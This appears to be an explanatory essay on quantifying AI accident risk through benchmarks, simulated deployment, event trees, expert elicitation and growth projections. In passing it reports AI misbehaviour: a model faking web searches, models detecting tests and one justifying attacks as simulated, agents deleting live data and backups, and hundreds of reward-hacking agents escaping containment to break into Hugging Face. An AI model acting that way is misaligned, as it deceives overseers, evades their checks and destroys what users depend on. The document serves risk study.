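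Safety benchmarks, which are sets of test questions used to compare models, often blur this distinction. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of questions passed or failed. They argue that these shares shouldn't be called probabilities of unsafe behaviour, because real users ask different questions in different proportions. As a partial correction, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. After the correction, the model would fail to refuse a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a hateful one about once in 15,000. These estimates are still rough, because test requests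 may be easier or harder to refuse than real ones.

The mix of tasks matters just as much for ordinary errors. Zhao cites an experiment in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%.

OpenAI has tried to address this by testing new models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. They count the bad replies to forecast how often such replies will occur after release, then check the forecast against real use. OpenAI says in *Predicting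 model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it has begun using the method alongside its other checks.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live service, which they consider fixable.

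These forecasts are more useful than a benchmark score because anyone with the data can check whether they were right. Outsiders can make less accurate forecasts from public conversations, with an average error of about 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's private data. Neither method helps much with very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one.

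Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Running an untested model on live systems could also cause the accident the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to imitate how the files and websites respond. When the imitating model had the original records and a copy of the code, another model did no better than guessing at telling real sessions from simulated ones.

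### Models that recognise tests

Realistic tests also matter because a model can recognize unrealistic ones. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of conventional test runs as tests, and wrongly labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution" made many of the tests recognizable. The rate at which it labeled simulated conversations as tests was much closer to the rate for real ones.

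This shows that a model can recognise most tests when asked to, but not that it behaves differently in them. Without being asked, the model also mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in between 1.2% and 26.8% of runs in alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers' monitors also judged more often in these tests that this awareness had affected the model's decisions.

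The resulting error can go in either direction. If a model behaves well because it thinks somebody is checking, the measured failure rate will be too low. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, justified going ahead with attacks on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, so a test that looks artificial could exaggerate how often such a model does harm in real use. An assessor therefore can't correct the error by multiplying every test result by the same safety factor. More runs of the same test won't help either, because they narrow the uncertainty interval around the wrong number.

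Tests sometimes leave out the situation that matters. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal the misbehaviour behind its hacking incidents. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. With zero trials of that combination, the rule of three gives no bound on the failure rate.

### How long the evidence lasts

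A failure rate applies to a particular version of a system. Zhao includes in the version the model, its standing instructions, filters, sources of information and the software that directs requests, any of which a company may change without telling users. In principle, the assessor should check after any such change whether the old evidence still applies.

Evidence from an older model can still help predict how often a new one will fail. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation-based forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simple guess that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but it was no better on average. Many rates had hardly changed between the two models. A typical rate varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it did from one model to the next, although changes to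 the model's instructions during that time may explain some of the weekly variation.

The guess is poor when a new kind of failure appears. Calculator hacking arrived with GPT-5.1, and data on earlier models could not have given its rate. It therefore seems reasonable to start from the previous version's rate for common, familiar failures and adjust it as results come in. For rare and severe failures, it is safer to restart the count, even though this makes the bounds much weaker. If the furniture company's supplier updates the agent every three months, each version does only about 60 clean-up runs. If none of them fails, the 95% upper bound for that version is about 5% per run. Pooling a full year of 250 runs without a failure lowers the bound to 1.2%, but this assumes that no update made the agent more likely to delete live records.

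## Estimating the chance of a serious accident from chains of events and expert judgement

Counting works for failures that happen fairly often. But a serious accident usually takes several failures in a row, and the whole sequence may never have happened. An assessor can still break the sequence into steps, measure how often the common steps occur, ask experts to estimate the rest, and multiply the probabilities together. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment.

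The method comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. Meltdowns were too rare for their rate to be measured directly, but pumps, valves and operators fail often enough to measure. The 1975 study combined such failure rates into an estimate of about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

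Critics objected mainly to how certain the study made that figure look. In 1978 a review group that the commission had set up under the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group also thought the method sound and wanted the commission to use it more. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, two months before a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted.

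### An event tree with invented numbers

An event tree, unlike a fault tree, starts from a first failure and follows it forwards through each safeguard. Suppose the supplier of the furniture company's agent wants to know how often its customers will permanently lose records. In this example, which uses invented figures, customers give the agent a million tasks a year. The agent sends a destructive command to live data in one task out of 10,000, or 100 times a year. A filter misses 10% of these commands. When a command gets through, the customer's backup fails 20% of the time.

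| Path through the tree | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks the command | 100 × 0.9 | 90 |
| The command gets through and the customer restores the records | 100 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 8 |
| The command gets through and the backup fails | 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 2 |

The supplier should therefore expect an average of two permanent losses a year. If the losses are independent, about one year in seven will have none. The other two rows are useful because those events happen often enough to check the estimates. If customers report 40 restored databases in a year instead of eight, something in the tree is wrong, and the supplier can look for the error before many more records are lost.

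Each probability applies only to cases that have reached that point in the tree. The 20% is the chance that a backup fails after a destructive command has hit the database, which may be very different from the chance that it fails in a routine test. Suppose that a single credential opens both the database and the backups. An agent that holds it can delete both, as at PocketOS, so the backups now fail in 90% of these cases, even though the backup program works as well as before. The filter still lets ten commands through, so the estimate rises from two losses a year to nine.

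### When safeguards fail together

The shared credential is an example of common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards or many systems at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which is about protecting people in physics laboratories, treats the problem with a simple formula. Let q_c be the chance that a shared cause defeats both of two safeguards, and let q_1 and q_2 be the chances that each one fails for reasons of its own. Then:

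chance that both fail = q_c + (1 − q_c) × q_1 × q_2

If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times and share no cause of failure, both fail together once in 10,000 times. Adding a shared cause that disables both once in 1,000 times raises this to 11 in 10,000. Making one safeguard ten times as reliable would then cut joint failures by only about 8%, because nearly all of them come from the shared cause. Making the safeguards differ, for instance in technology, signal paths or power supply, helps more. The supplier could ask its customers to keep backups with another company, under a credential that the agent never sees.

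Software safeguards are especially likely to fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, apparently because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a comparable result for programs written by twelve AI models across 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

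Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found the same problem in safeguards for agents. Two AI checkers each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. An AI checker paired with a set of fixed rules came close to the rate expected from independence. Some of the overlap between the AI checkers may arise because certain actions are hard for anyone to judge, but Yang could not determine how much. Whatever the cause, if the supplier added a second checker that also missed 10% of commands, permanent losses would fall from two a year to 0.2 if the checkers' misses were independent, but only to about one with an overlap like the one Yang measured.

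*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers the techniques developers use to make the models themselves safe. If three such techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail together is 0.1% when their failures are independent, but up to 10% when they share a weakness. Nobody has the data to say where real techniques fall between these two figures.

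Multiplying probabilities can also mislead when many agents run at once. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) models the Hugging Face break-in as a chain of five events that must all happen in the same run: the agent cheats at its task, escapes from its test environment, gains usable access to an outside system, persists there, and goes undetected. If each event had a 10% chance, one run in 100,000 would end in an incident. But about 700 agents took part in the real break-in and shared what they learned, so once a few had found a way out, escaping became much easier for the others. Multiplying the chance for a single run by the number of runs would not account for this.

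### Carrying ranges through the tree

The supplier doesn't know any of its three probabilities exactly. It can give each one a range, wide enough that the true value has a 90% chance of lying inside it:

| Input | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a destructive command | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Destructive commands that the filter misses | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
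| Backups that fail when needed | 10% | 20% | 40% |

Multiplying the three low values gives 0.07 losses a year, and multiplying the three high values gives 60. The three inputs are unlikely to all lie at the same extreme, so analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between about 0.25 and 16 losses a year.

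The middle result is still two, but the average is 4.4, because the true figure could be much further above two than below it. An insurer that multiplied the best guesses would charge less than half of what it should expect to pay out. The simulation also shows that about 60% of the spread comes from the first row, so the supplier would learn more from testing how often the agent sends destructive commands than from another study of backups.

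This calculation assumes that the three inputs are unrelated, but a more resourceful agent might send more destructive commands, get more of them past the filter and reach more backups. If all three inputs rise and fall together, the 90% range widens to the full 0.07 to 60. The ranges also don't cover the shared credential. The supplier could estimate a probability for that too, but it would do better to ask its customers to check, which takes about ten minutes.

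### Versions of the method for AI

Because an AI model has no parts with known failure rates, Wisakanto and colleagues don't ask for exact probabilities. The assessor places each scenario in a broad likelihood band, typically spanning a factor of ten or more, does the same for severity, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. Bands seem about right for the current evidence, since even the supplier's fairly simple tree gave a range of nearly two orders of magnitude.

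In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) aim to express risk in numbers, such as the chance that damage exceeds a certain sum in a year. For each scenario they build a chain of events, estimate the risk without AI and then with it, and use Monte Carlo simulation to carry the ranges of their estimates through the chain. They have tested the method mostly on cyberattacks, so their chains start with the number of attackers and how often each one tries, continue with the chance of success at each step, and end with the damage.

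A chain of events for an accident has to start with exposure, such as the supplier's million tasks, instead of attackers and their attempts, because nobody is trying to cause the harm. Comparing the risk with a world without AI may also make no sense, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge for loss of control. Their damage estimates for cyberattacks therefore can't be used as estimates for accidents, though the method for combining the steps also works well for accidents.

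To estimate how much AI helps an attacker, the researchers choose specific test tasks and ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at the next step with help from a model that can solve a given task but nothing harder. They use the answers to convert test scores into inputs for the chain. In a small check of the process, they sent a security expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring, but he was one person working in a field with a long record of real attacks, and few people could spot a false figure for an accident that has never happened.

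The method is also slow, since experts may need up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. Murray and colleagues therefore tried replacing the experts with language models. The models' estimates closely followed the trend in one of two groups of human experts, but the models gave lower estimates of how useful an AI that had mastered a standard set of hacking puzzles would be to an attacker. No version of the method has become standard. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods without specifying which methods qualify, and that experts have not agreed on this either.

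### How to ask experts for a probability

Some steps in a chain of events have no data, so experts have to guess their probability. Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for reducing the error in those guesses.

Expert elicitation starts with a question whose answer could later be checked. The supplier might ask, "Of 100 destructive commands that reach a customer's live database, after how many will the customer be unable to restore the records within 30 days?" "How reliable are the backups?" is too vague, because two experts who agree completely could give different answers. The experts then practise on questions with known answers, mainly to find out how overconfident they are. Most people who say they are 90% sure the answer lies within a range are wrong much more than 10% of the time.

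Murray and colleagues use the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range. The group then discusses the answers and can discover that members interpreted the question differently, for example that one was thinking of small shops and another of banks. Afterwards each expert revises their own estimate, and an analyst combines the results. The experts make estimates before the discussion because otherwise the most senior or most talkative person tends to set the number for everybody.

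The simplest way to combine the estimates is to give every expert equal weight, as Murray and colleagues do. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by performance instead, with no weight for those who perform poorly enough. To measure performance, the analyst mixes the real questions with others whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. Experts score well if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they claimed and are narrow enough to be informative. For example, an expert who says that backups fail between 0% and 100% of the time is always right, but deserves hardly any weight because the range is so wide.

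Suppose three experts think that backups fail in 5%, 20% and 60% of cases. Equal weights give an average of about 28%, or 2.8 permanent losses a year in the supplier's tree. If the second expert did far better on the questions with known answers and gets a weight of 0.8, with 0.1 for each of the others, the weighted average is 22.5%, or about 2.3 losses a year.

Cooke's method depends on test questions that resemble the real ones. These are easy to write for backups but very hard to write for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. An analyst could test experts on next year's benchmark scores or the number of outages at a cloud company, but someone who predicts those well may be no better than other experts at judging whether an AI system will kill a million people.

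### The MIT assessment of 24 risks

The largest recent attempt to get numbers from AI risk experts is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a team based partly at MIT. The team recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 completed all three. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

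According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, the question was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk over the next five years, assuming no additional measures against AI risks. Experts divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave catastrophe at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The figures for five of the most severe risks, and for misalignment, were:

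| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, 2025–2030 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | Misuse, misalignment and accidents mixed |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | Misuse |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | Mostly structural |
| Misalignment | About 17% | Mostly accidents, with misalignment as the cause |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | Structural, though it makes accidents more likely |
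| False information | 12.8% | Mostly accidents, since it covers only unintended falsehoods |

These numbers look alarming partly because the threshold for catastrophe is lower than the word suggests. More than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy around the world would all qualify. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the most severe level that any of those harms reached. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is therefore not the chance of a million deaths, and some experts may have been thinking mainly about financial losses.

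Saeri and colleagues warn against adding up the rows, because the risks overlap and would probably materialise together. The definition of dangerous capabilities, for example, includes help with weapons, which has its own row. Treating the risks as independent would overlook this: 18 independent risks, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, would give an 85% chance of at least one. There is no row for accidents as a whole, and their overall chance cannot be calculated from the published averages.

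The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, covers only the uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual views were more spread out, and experts disagreed sharply about how much weight to give catastrophe, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and only specialists in each risk assessed it. Nobody can yet say how accurate the panel was, because the five-year period ends in 2030.

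When the experts imagined that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, their estimate for misalignment fell to 9% and their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. But the survey didn't specify the precautions. Some experts may have pictured strict licensing and others a few more tests, so the lower estimates are little help in judging what any particular measure would achieve.

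### Surveys and tournaments on human extinction

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked about much worse outcomes in a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group was asked the same question, except that the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and gave a median of 10%.

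The second answer ought to be lower, because every disaster caused by uncontrollable AI is also a disaster caused by AI advances. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning one particular route to disaster apparently made the disaster seem more likely. The second question is also closer to a question about accidents, whereas the first also covers misuse and war. Anyone who quotes one of these medians should say which question it answers. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of the researchers gave an outcome this bad at least a 10% chance, so a median alone doesn't show how widely they disagreed.

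The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. They argued in teams for months, with prizes for good reasoning. At the end, the median expert on AI gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups. The questions did not separate accidents from misuse.

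The tournament's shorter-term questions allow a partial check on accuracy. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more so. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low extinction figure somewhat less, but not a reason to adopt the experts' figure. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. A group that does this will have the more accurate estimate whenever an extreme outcome happens, whether or not it understood the cause.

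Saeri and colleagues compared their MIT panel's estimates with tournament forecasts, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The panel's figures are often more than fifty times as high. Different definitions may explain much of the gap, though there is no way to tell how much. The tournaments' definition of a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, while the panel's required one million, or none if the financial loss was large enough.

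### A precise answer from weak inputs

A simulation published in June 2026 combined a chain of events with expert opinion and gave a 12.8% chance that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its 90% interval, 11.3% to 14.4%, is far narrower than the spread of answers in any of the surveys.

The model contains six threats, such as an AI system that accumulates power or one that disables its off switch. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers against it, such as isolating the system or international rules. The researchers multiplied each threat's starting probability by the chances that its barriers fail, then added the six results to get 12.8%. About a fifth of that total comes from deliberate misuse, one of the six threats, so even taken at face value it is not the probability of an accident.

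Most of the inputs are loose interpretations of other people's work. For example, the researchers inferred a 50% to 70% chance that isolation would fail from an online discussion of games in which one person plays a captive AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. For many of the other inputs, they acknowledge in their notes that they found no direct source for the number. Using such inputs is understandable, because better sources often don't exist, but they can't support an interval three percentage points wide.

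The interval is narrow because the simulation draws each input independently, so high draws for some cancel out low draws for others. The same formula gives about 4% if every input is at the bottom of its range and about 30% if every input is at the top. In the researchers' own sensitivity test, changing only the six starting probabilities moved the result from 8.2% to 17.9%, well outside the interval that was supposed to contain 90% of the uncertainty.

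Independence is also a particularly poor assumption here because the model includes better alignment techniques as a barrier against three of the six threats. If those techniques work badly against one threat, they will probably work badly against the other two. The researchers acknowledge that they ignored such connections, yet they take the narrow interval as a sign that the result is robust.

The severity score has a more basic problem. The researchers report an average severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale once humans have lost control, and infer that safeguards would usually limit the damage. But their listed inputs give roughly that score only when multiplied by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the six consequences add up to about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 10.

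### Whether the numbers help

Anyone can find these faults because the researchers published their formula and inputs, and this is the main argument for using numbers. A report that called loss of control "a significant possibility" would have rested on the same guesses, but nobody could have checked them. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction can be useful even when it is wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the analyst knows to look for the faulty step. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, so it rarely prompts that search.

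These estimates are also more reliable for comparing options than for predicting totals. The supplier's estimate of two losses a year depends on three uncertain inputs, any of which could be badly wrong. But giving the backups their own credential cuts permanent losses by a factor of 4.5, from nine to two, and that ratio doesn't depend on how much the filter misses or how often the agent sends destructive commands. The supplier can therefore use the tree to decide what to fix first, even if it trusts none of the totals.

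The main argument against giving a number is that people remember a figure such as "12.8%" and forget the assumptions behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had this problem with the Reactor Safety Study, and in 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, the part that most people read. Stating a range helps only if it accounts for shared causes and weak sources. Otherwise, the range makes the false precision more convincing.

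Missing paths are harder to deal with. The supplier's tree, like the earlier fault tree, leaves out an agent that quietly enters wrong addresses. If this happened to three customers a year and their backups copied the errors, the true total would be five permanent losses instead of two, and making the existing branches more precise would not reveal the error. Tests are unlikely to reveal it either, since Yu and colleagues found that 81% of safety benchmarks cover only risks defined in advance. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models omit some paths, but set their contribution to zero for simplicity.

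Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row covers scenarios missing from the list, and a value of zero there is almost certainly wrong. An assessor could instead enter a rough allowance based on how well earlier hazard lists predicted incidents. The English hospital teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of 22 later incidents. If the supplier's tree were equally incomplete, two losses a year from the listed paths would imply about 3.4 in total. This correction is better than none, but a hospital ward is a poor model for an AI agent, and the correction needed could easily be several times larger.

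For the rarest accidents, the chance that the analyst has made a mistake can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose an analyst calculates that a disaster has a one in a million chance of happening each year, and is 99.9% sure that the calculation is sound. If the calculation is wrong, the chance might be one in 100. The 0.1% chance of a mistake then adds one in 100,000 to the yearly risk, ten times as much as the calculated risk itself. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues made this argument in 2010 about particle accelerators, whose physics is much better understood than the behaviour of AI agents. Whether to believe that an AI disaster has a one in a million chance therefore depends mostly on how rarely the analyst makes mistakes.

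## Projecting accidents as AI use grows

The supplier of the furniture company's agent expects two permanent losses of customer records a year from a million tasks. It hopes to sell ten times as many tasks next year, with a better model, and wants to know how many losses to expect then. The simplest projection is a multiplication:

expected accidents = exposure × failure rate

If use grows tenfold and the failure rate halves, accidents rise fivefold, for example from two a year to ten. The failure rate would have to fall tenfold to keep the total at two.

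When both quantities change steadily, it is easier to compare how fast they change. If use doubles every U months and the failure rate halves every F months, then:

accidents after t months = accidents now × 2^(t/U − t/F)

If AI use doubles every six months and the failure rate halves every twelve, accidents double every year. They fall only if the failure rate halves faster than use doubles. The starting failure rate should come from counting failures in a known number of runs, because public incident totals also rise when journalists take more interest.

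### Longer tasks and wider permissions

The multiplication assumes that a task next year will be like a task this year, which is doubtful for agents. The best-known measure of how demanding their tasks are becoming is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers measure how long skilled people take on each task, then fit a curve relating those times to a model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's estimated chance of success is 50%.

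The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year.

If customers respond by giving the agent longer tasks, each task will contain more commands, and so more chances to send a destructive one. They may also let the agent into more of their systems. These invented figures show what that does to the supplier's projection:

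| Change next year | Effect | Permanent losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | | 2 |
| Ten times as many tasks | × 10 | 20 |
| Failure rate per command halves | × 0.5 | 10 |
| Three times as many commands per task | × 3 | 30 |
| Agents get access to backups, which now fail in 40% of cases instead of 20% | × 2 | 60 |

The result is six times the simple projection. The average loss may also rise, since an agent with access to the payroll can do more damage than one confined to a test folder.

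But a tenfold longer horizon doesn't mean ten times as many commands. METR stresses that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent works by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. The supplier would get a better estimate by counting commands in its own logs.

There is also some dispute about the time horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time matters more for a projection. However, successive tenfold increases in the horizon may not be equally difficult.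 Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's. Models' judgement also seems to lag. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. An assessor who takes the task length and failure rate from clean tests will therefore probably overestimate what agents can do and underestimate how often they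 go wrong.

There is less data on permissions, but it clearly points to agents being given more of them. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* tracks publicly released tools that let agents reach outside software. In about a year, the number of tools rose from around 5,000 to 177,000, and downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Over 16 months, the share of downloads going to tools for taking actions, rather than reading or analysing, grew from about a quarter to 65%. The number of tool sets that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

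Download counts are a poor measure of how often agents run, since one person may use a tool all day and another may never open it. Software development also accounts for 90% of downloads, so they are weak evidence about agents in hospitals or banks. Use by the general public can grow faster than these figures suggest. Matias and Zhang note that Muse, an agent system that Meta released in September 2026, quickly passed four million users. An assessor projecting a total should project each kind of use separately, because a tenfold rise in agents making payments matters more than a tenfold rise in agents reading calendars.

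### One fault in many places

Suppose a thousand companies use the furniture company's agent in the same way and together expect 20 deletions of live records a year. If the deletions have unrelated causes, the total will vary a little from year to year, but the chance of 40 or more in a given year is only about one in 19,000.

Now suppose that only half of the expected deletions have unrelated causes and the rest come from bad updates to the model that all the agents share. A bad update occurs once every 50 years on average and makes the agents at 500 companies delete live records within days. Bad updates therefore add an average of 500/50, or ten, deletions a year to the ten from unrelated causes, so the expected total is still 20.

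| | Unrelated faults only | Half from a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deletions per year | 20 | 20 |
| Deletions in a typical year | About 20 | About 10 |
| Chance of 500 or more in a year | Practically zero | About 2% |

The shared fault also makes the record misleading. An insurer who watches the second group for ten years has an 82% chance of seeing no bad update. In that case, the insurer would estimate an average of about ten accidents a year, half the true figure.

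Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The nearest AI example, which was milder, came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model began flattering users and endorsing bad ideas, although OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. The company started withdrawing the update within days.

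That withdrawal shows that when many people use the same model, one repair can also reach all of them. This works less well for open models, because a developer can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

Using models from several companies spreads the risk only partly, because different models can make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Releasing updates in stages is cheaper. If the supplier sends the bad update to ten companies first and waits a week, it should see about five deletions and can stop the rollout. Staged releases don't protect against a fault that appears only when something changes for all the agents at once, such as a website they all use.

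### How large the largest accidents could be

The expected number of accidents does not measure how severe they will be. In many fields, most losses are small, but the largest are large enough to account for much of the total. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed.

In an invented example, AI agents cause 1,000 accidents a year that cost at least $10,000 each, and the share above a given loss falls in inverse proportion to that loss. A tenth of the accidents then cost at least $100,000 and a thousandth cost at least $10 million, so there is one of those a year. The general formula has an exponent, α, that sets how quickly large losses become rare:

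accidents per year costing at least x = 1,000 × ($10,000/x)^α

The example has α = 1. The other columns show how much depends on that choice.

| Loss of at least | α = 0.7 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 a year | 1,000 a year | 1,000 a year |
| $1 million | 40 a year | 10 a year | 1 a year |
| $10 million | 8 a year | 1 a year | 1 in 32 years |
| $1 billion | 1 in 3 years | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 32,000 years |

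With α = 1, accidents costing between $10,000 and $100,000 add up to about $23 million a year, as do those in each higher tenfold range. Accidents between $10,000 and $10 million therefore cost about $69 million a year. Those between $10 million and $10 billion cost another $69 million a year on average, although only about one happens each year. The expected loss keeps growing as the curve extends to larger accidents, so the assessor has to decide how large a loss is physically or economically possible before quoting an average.

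As AI use grows, accidents of every size become more frequent. If they become ten times as common and α stays at 1, the loss to expect once a year rises from $10 million to $100 million.

There is little data on which exponent would suit AI accidents. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found in 2010 that the number of people whose data was lost in a breach followed a curve of this kind, with an exponent of about 0.7. Data breaches are a plausible comparison for AI agents that handle customer records. But most breaches come from deliberate attacks or lost laptops, so the 0.7 would need checking before anyone applied it to AI accidents.

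### Why small accidents may not predict large ones

Estimating the frequency of large accidents by extending a curve fitted to small ones assumes that large accidents start the same way as small ones and only progress further. An assessor will be tempted to use this method when the record contains a thousand small accidents and no large ones.

Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, popularized a similar assumption in 1931. He estimated that of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that cutting minor injuries would cut deaths in proportion.

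Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, later looked for the records behind the ratio and could not find them. More importantly, he objected that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion in 2005 killed 15 workers. The independent panel that investigated BP's refineries concluded that the company had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. How often workers trip over hoses has hardly any connection with whether a tower is overflowing with fuel.

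An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating fewer made-up answers as evidence that its agents respect their permissions. The attack on Hugging Face depended on hundreds of agents sharing what they had found, so counting individual agents' mistakes would not have shown how large such an event could be.

Small accidents are a much better guide to large ones when they are an early stage of them. In the supplier's event tree, every database that a customer restores from a backup would have been permanently lost if the backup had failed too. If these cases double, the supplier has good reason to expect permanent losses to double as well. A rise in wrong product descriptions gives no such reason, because they are not a step towards losing a database.

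### Learning from accidents and relaxing after successes

Failure rates also change because people react to accidents. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai reported in 2010 that organisations that launch rockets into orbit improved more after failures than after successes. There are signs of this in AI. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to requests from programs after the PocketOS deletion, and AISI introduced live monitoring after its own incident.

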